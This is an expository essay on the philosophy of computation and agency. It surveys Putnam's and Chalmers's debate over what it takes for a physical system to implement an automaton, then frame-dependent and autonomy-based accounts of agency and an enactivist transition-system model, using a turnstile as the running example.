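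The rock also lacks the transitions that the light never made. Suppose the light has a third state, Fault, from which it returns to Stop. No fault occurred between 12:00 and 12:07, so Putnam's construction maps no condition of the rock to Fault, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that transition. The rock matches one run of the machine, just as a cabinet that has only ever received dimes may match one run of the drinks machine.

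Putnam objected that claims about what would have happened depend on vague comparisons between possible worlds. Chalmers replies that he needs no such comparison, because he requires only that *b* follow *a* however the system came to be in *a*, much as a law of nature holds in all circumstances and not just between 12:00 and 12:07.

### Clocks, dials and paper rolls

Chalmers concedes that a slightly better-equipped rock would meet these objections. It needs a clock, which is any part that goes reliably through a fixed sequence of conditions, and a dial, which is any part that stays at whatever setting it has. We can then map each combination of clock reading and dial setting to a state of the traffic light:

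| Clock reading | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | Fault |
| 2 | Go | Stop |
| 3 | Stop | Go |
| 4 | Go | Stop |

If the dial is at 1, the rock goes through Stop, Go, Stop and Go. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have started in Fault and gone to Stop. Every rule in the light's table now holds, including the one the light never used. The method works for any machine without inputs, as long as the dial has enough settings and the clock never runs out of readings.

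Chalmers thinks that clocks are common and that most physical systems contain a dial, since even marks on a rock can serve as one. Putnam's result therefore still holds almost unchanged for machines without inputs. In Chalmers's view, this shows only that such machines are too simple to describe a mind. They can only follow a fixed path from any state into a cycle, like a wind-up toy, whereas a person would have acted differently if events had gone differently.

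A machine with inputs is harder to imitate, because the same state must lead to different states after different inputs. A clock alone can't do this, since it advances the same way after a coin as after a push. Putnam made the weaker claim that anything with the right outputs for its inputs implements such a machine, whatever happens inside it.

This claim also becomes true once we add a part. An input memory goes into a different condition for every possible sequence of inputs. For instance, we could fit an ordinary turnstile with a paper roll that prints C for each coin and P for each push. The turnstile then implements the three-state table with the useless Overpaid state:

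- It is in Overpaid if the roll ends in CC.
- It is in Unlocked if the roll ends in a single C.
- It is in Locked if the roll ends in P or is blank.

Every transition in the three-state table now holds, although nothing in the turnstile reads the roll. A strip of paper can thus give a turnstile the state Overpaid, the kind of state over which behaviourists and functionalists disagreed. According to Chalmers, anyone with the right behaviour would likewise implement a given machine if they carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs. He finds this counterintuitive but sees no easy way to avoid it for ordinary finite-state machines.

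He also gives an argument that needs no added parts, only the fact that machines with the same behaviour reduce to the same smallest machine. If a system's mental properties depended only on the simplest machine that can produce its behaviour, systems that behave alike would have the same mental properties, and functionalism would amount to behaviourism. Functionalists who want to avoid this have to reject that premise or stop using finite-state machines as their model of the mind.

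### States with parts

Chalmers prefers to change the model to a combinatorial-state automaton, in which a state is a list of components, each with its own set of possible values and its own rule for changing. MIT's vending machine can be described this way, with one component for the number of Cokes left and another for whether a quarter has been inserted. For a physical system to implement the automaton, each component must correspond to a separate region of the system, and the rules must hold for every combination of values.

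If the list is finite, a finite-state machine can do everything a combinatorial machine can, but far fewer physical things implement the combinatorial machine. Suppose we try to imitate the vending machine with two paper rolls, one for stock and one for payment, each recording only the quarters so far. If we swap the payment roll for one with an extra quarter on it, the next quarter should complete a sale and reduce the stock by one. But the stock roll prints the same thing with or without the swap, so it can't represent the right stock in both cases.

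The imitation works only if each roll also copies everything on the other rolls at every step. With three components, each record becomes three times as long at each step, and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. No physical system could sustain this growth for long. Chalmers concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex combinatorial machine has the right sort of causal structure.

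He leaves two problems open. His definition still admits systems that grow in this way, which are logically possible even if physics rules them out. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition but doesn't work out the details. The definition may also be too strict, because a computer can move a value around its memory, so that no single region corresponds to it. But without any requirement of separate regions, any system that implements the equivalent finite-state machine also implements the combinatorial one.

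Curtis Brown suggests that finite combinatorial machines without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to the ones Chalmers wanted to exclude. If that is right, Chalmers needs inputs as well as structured states to exclude trivial implementations.

Some philosophers doubt that unused transitions should matter. Suppose a turnstile's coin slot jams on a day when nobody tries to pay. Everything happens as it would have anyway, but on Chalmers's definition the turnstile no longer implements its table. This is the right result if we want to know what the turnstile would do for a passenger with a coin, but it is less clearly right for conscious experience. As Chalmers reports, Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could not change what the system experiences. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, also rejects the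 weight Chalmers gives to what would have happened, but does not try to establish Putnam's full conclusion.

Chalmers allows the observer some choice, because most things implement more than one machine. We can describe the vending machine by its payments alone or by its payments and stock together. But choosing a description doesn't make it true. Chalmers therefore rejects John Searle's claim that, under the right interpretation, a wall runs the word processor WordStar, because the wall almost certainly lacks the transitions WordStar requires.

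Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a single system to implement several different complex machines at once. If implementing the right machine is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds, and Shagrir counts this possibility against the premise. Chalmers accepts the possibility and suggests attributing a mind to the combination of a system and a machine it implements.

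### The Martian's machines

According to Block, a thing can satisfy a machine table even if something outside it causes its changes of state. For example, a turnstile might have no controller, only a clerk who watches the coin slot and moves the latch by hand. The turnstile satisfies the table, although none of its own states causes the next. Block notes that we could count the clerk as part of the machine, but that would be a different system.

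McCarthy and Hayes face the same choice in their account of "can", because what a machine can do depends on how we divide the world into machines. They imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees a group of interacting people, while the other treats all the heads as one machine and all the bodies as another. The first Martian could point out that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads. When the meeting ends, the heads stop interacting with one another, but each still interacts with its own body.

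McCarthy and Hayes also give a general argument that our usual division is more than a habit. It starts with a machine that has *k* states and no inputs, and asks how easily it divides into two:

1. Write the *k* states in different squares of a grid with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *mn* is at least *k*. There are *mn* × (*mn* − 1) × … × (*mn* − *k* + 1) ways to do this.
2. Treat the row as the state of one smaller machine, *B*, and the column as the state of another, *C*.
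3. Let *B* and *C* send each other their states as signals, then merge any signals that have the same effect. This leaves *r* signals from *B* to *C* and *s* signals from *C* to *B*.
4. Compare the number of machines with *k* states to the number of pairs with small *r* and *s*. Only a few machines divide so simply, so one that does is very unlikely to have a second simple division that differs by more than the names of the states.

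They conclude that our division of the world into people and things very probably has a "unique, objective and usually preferred status". They don't think the count is worth working out in detail, but an example shows the scale. If 10,000 labelled states are arranged in a 100 by 100 grid, there are 10^40,000 possible transition functions on them. If *B* and *C* each have only two signals, the transition table for each smaller machine has 200 entries with 100 choices for each, and there are 2^100 ways to assign signals to its states. This gives about 10^860 pairs of smaller machines. The states can be placed in the grid in about 10^35,659 ways, so at most about 10^36,520 of the possible machines divide this simply, which is fewer than one in 10^3,400.

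The example supports the claim that simple divisions are rare, but it doesn't show that a second is unlikely when one exists, because a machine built from small parts may divide simply in several ways. Suppose two automatic gates each have a timer that sends "open" or "close" to a motor, and every timer and motor has 100 states. If we group the parts by gate, nothing passes between the two groups. If we group the timers together and the motors together, as the second Martian would, the timers send one of four combinations of signals and the motors send nothing back. Four is still very few compared with the 10,000 states in each group.

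Machines like these are rare among all possible machines, but engineers build them all the time, so the first Martian's informal argument is better than the count. Fewer signals pass between the gates than between the timers and the motors, whoever is watching. This is an objective reason to prefer one division, but there may not always be a single best one. It also doesn't determine where to draw divisions within a person, which affects what McCarthy and Hayes would say the person can do.

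### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the boundary is only one of four choices an observer has to make. On the definition they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on an earlier choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. For the turnstile, the choices might look like this:

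| Condition | What the observer chooses | Possible answers for the turnstile |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | where the machine ends | the whole cabinet, or the controller alone |
| Source of action | which variables to include in a causal model | the controller releases the arms, or the coin does |
| Goal | what counts as a meaningful goal | to admit only people who have paid, or no goal at all |
| Adaptation | which changes in behaviour count | it adapts because a coin changes its response to a push, or it doesn't because its table stays the same |

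The argument about the boundary uses Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick may or may not count as part of the person depending on the activity. Moving the boundary of a learning program can also change important quantities, including which policy is optimal. The argument about the source of action relies on Kenton and colleagues, who state that their method for discovering agents is relative to the variables in the model.

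There is a strong case that the observer supplies much of the description when it includes goals. Any behaviour is optimal if every outcome has a reward of zero or if success is impossible. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of usefulness.

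The argument about adaptation is weaker. Two observers can agree that the turnstile's response changes and that its transition table does not, yet disagree about whether it "adapts" simply because they define the word differently.

The comparison with reference frames in physics is also incomplete. A passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the platform, and a formula converts between them. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof of their main claim, so they can't yet offer a similar conversion for agency. They call the choices arbitrary but hope to find principles for making them. If the parts' close interaction is a good reason to group them by gate, at least some of these choices are not arbitrary.

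### What a turnstile lacks

Abel and colleagues take their conditions largely from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), but they weaken the first one. In the original, a system must *define* its own individuality, and so distinguish itself from its surroundings, not just have a boundary. It must also be an active source of what it does, and regulate its activity by norms. An agent is then an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself as a result. Even very simple cell-like systems can meet this definition, and it isn't restricted to living things.

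The turnstile seems to fail all three conditions:

- *Individuality.* Its makers bolted the parts together and decided what belongs to it.
- *Source of activity.* A coin triggers the latch. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to drive itself as a whole, and not to depend on a local mechanism that something else sets off.
- *Norms.* Admitting only people who have paid is the operator's standard. The turnstile would last just as long if it let everyone through.

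A turnstile might count as a source of activity even though passengers supply the force that turns its arms. Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that energy is the right test. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements, yet gliding still seems to be an action. The turnstile likewise controls an outside force with a small movement of its latch.

They support the first condition with an argument. What belongs to a clock depends on someone who uses it to tell the time. If every individual needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another, and so on endlessly, so some things must distinguish themselves. But this follows only if being an individual consists in being distinguished by someone. The same number of signals passes between the two automatic gates whether or not anyone counts them, so the gates can be separate machines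 without an observer and without defining themselves.

A larger table could supply some of what the turnstile lacks. Suppose the turnstile runs on a solar battery, and we add rows that make it keep its arms shut and recharge whenever the battery is low. It now regulates its interactions with passengers in a way that helps keep it running. We can also state a norm that doesn't mention the operator, namely that the turnstile should avoid any sequence of outputs that would stop it working.

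But the same table could run on a mains-powered computer, with a stored number in place of the battery's charge, and nothing would happen to the computer if the number fell to zero. Only the turnstile depends on what the table makes it do. A larger table can therefore describe self-maintenance without guaranteeing that whatever runs it maintains itself. The solar turnstile is also far from being a cell, because it keeps its battery charged but doesn't make the battery, the arms or the rules.

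These requirements don't assume that agents resemble human beings. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) applies the idea of agency as organised autonomy to everything from simple cell-like systems to people. But the requirements do make the cell the standard example, and someone who begins with machine tables may reasonably ask why an agent should have to keep itself in existence. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that when a system does so, its norms belong to it and don't come from a designer or observer.

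### Transition systems without representations

Enactivists hold that cognition arises from an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, and radical enactivists deny that the simplest minds represent the world at all. In *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022) ask what mathematics even a radical enactivist could accept. They keep states and transitions but don't treat the states as having content.

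Their basic model, a transition system, consists of a set of states *X*, a set of labels *U*, and a set *T* of allowed transitions. If (*x*, *u*, *y*) is in *T*, the system can go from state *x* to state *y* under label *u*. The sets needn't be finite, and the system may have several possible next states or none. In a sensorimotor system, each label is a pair of a sensation and a motor action.

The agent and its environment are both systems of this kind. To couple them, we pair their states and keep only the transitions that both allow under the same label. If *T* is the environment's set of transitions and *T*′ is the agent's, the joint state can go from (*x*, *x*′) to (*y*, *y*′) under *u* exactly when (*x*, *u*, *y*) is in *T* and (*x*′, *u*, *y*′) is in *T*′.

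A simplified battery for the solar turnstile could have these transitions:

| Battery | Sensation | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | charged | open | Low |
| Charged | charged | rest | Charged |
| Low | low | open (the arms don't move) | Low |
| Low | low | rest | Charged |

On its own, this system lets the battery stay low forever, because "open" could occur at every step. Coupling it to a controller with a single state and two transitions, labelled (charged, open) and (low, rest), makes the battery alternate between Charged and Low, so it always becomes charged again.

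Weinstein and colleagues define an attractor as a set of states that every infinite run visits infinitely often. Charged is not an attractor of the battery system alone, but it becomes one when we add the controller. They propose that an agent is well attuned to its environment if coupling the two turns a set of desirable states into an attractor.

An observer who used the good regulator theorem could attribute a belief to the same controller, but only the trivial one that the battery is either charged or low. Weinstein and colleagues attribute no belief to it. The transitions are the same on both accounts, so they don't determine whether the controller represents anything. Weinstein and colleagues adopt the enactivist view as a starting point, without trying to prove that the controller represents nothing, and say they take no part in the debate about representation.

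Their model also doesn't depend on a special kind of boundary between agent and environment. The same kind of mathematics describes both, though they differ in the details of their structure. But the observer has to decide which states are desirable. In the example, Low wasn't an attractor before we added the controller, but it is one in the coupled system too, because the battery returns to it just as often. By this test, the controller is as well attuned to keeping the battery low as to keeping it charged, unless someone specifies which of the two is good for the turnstile.
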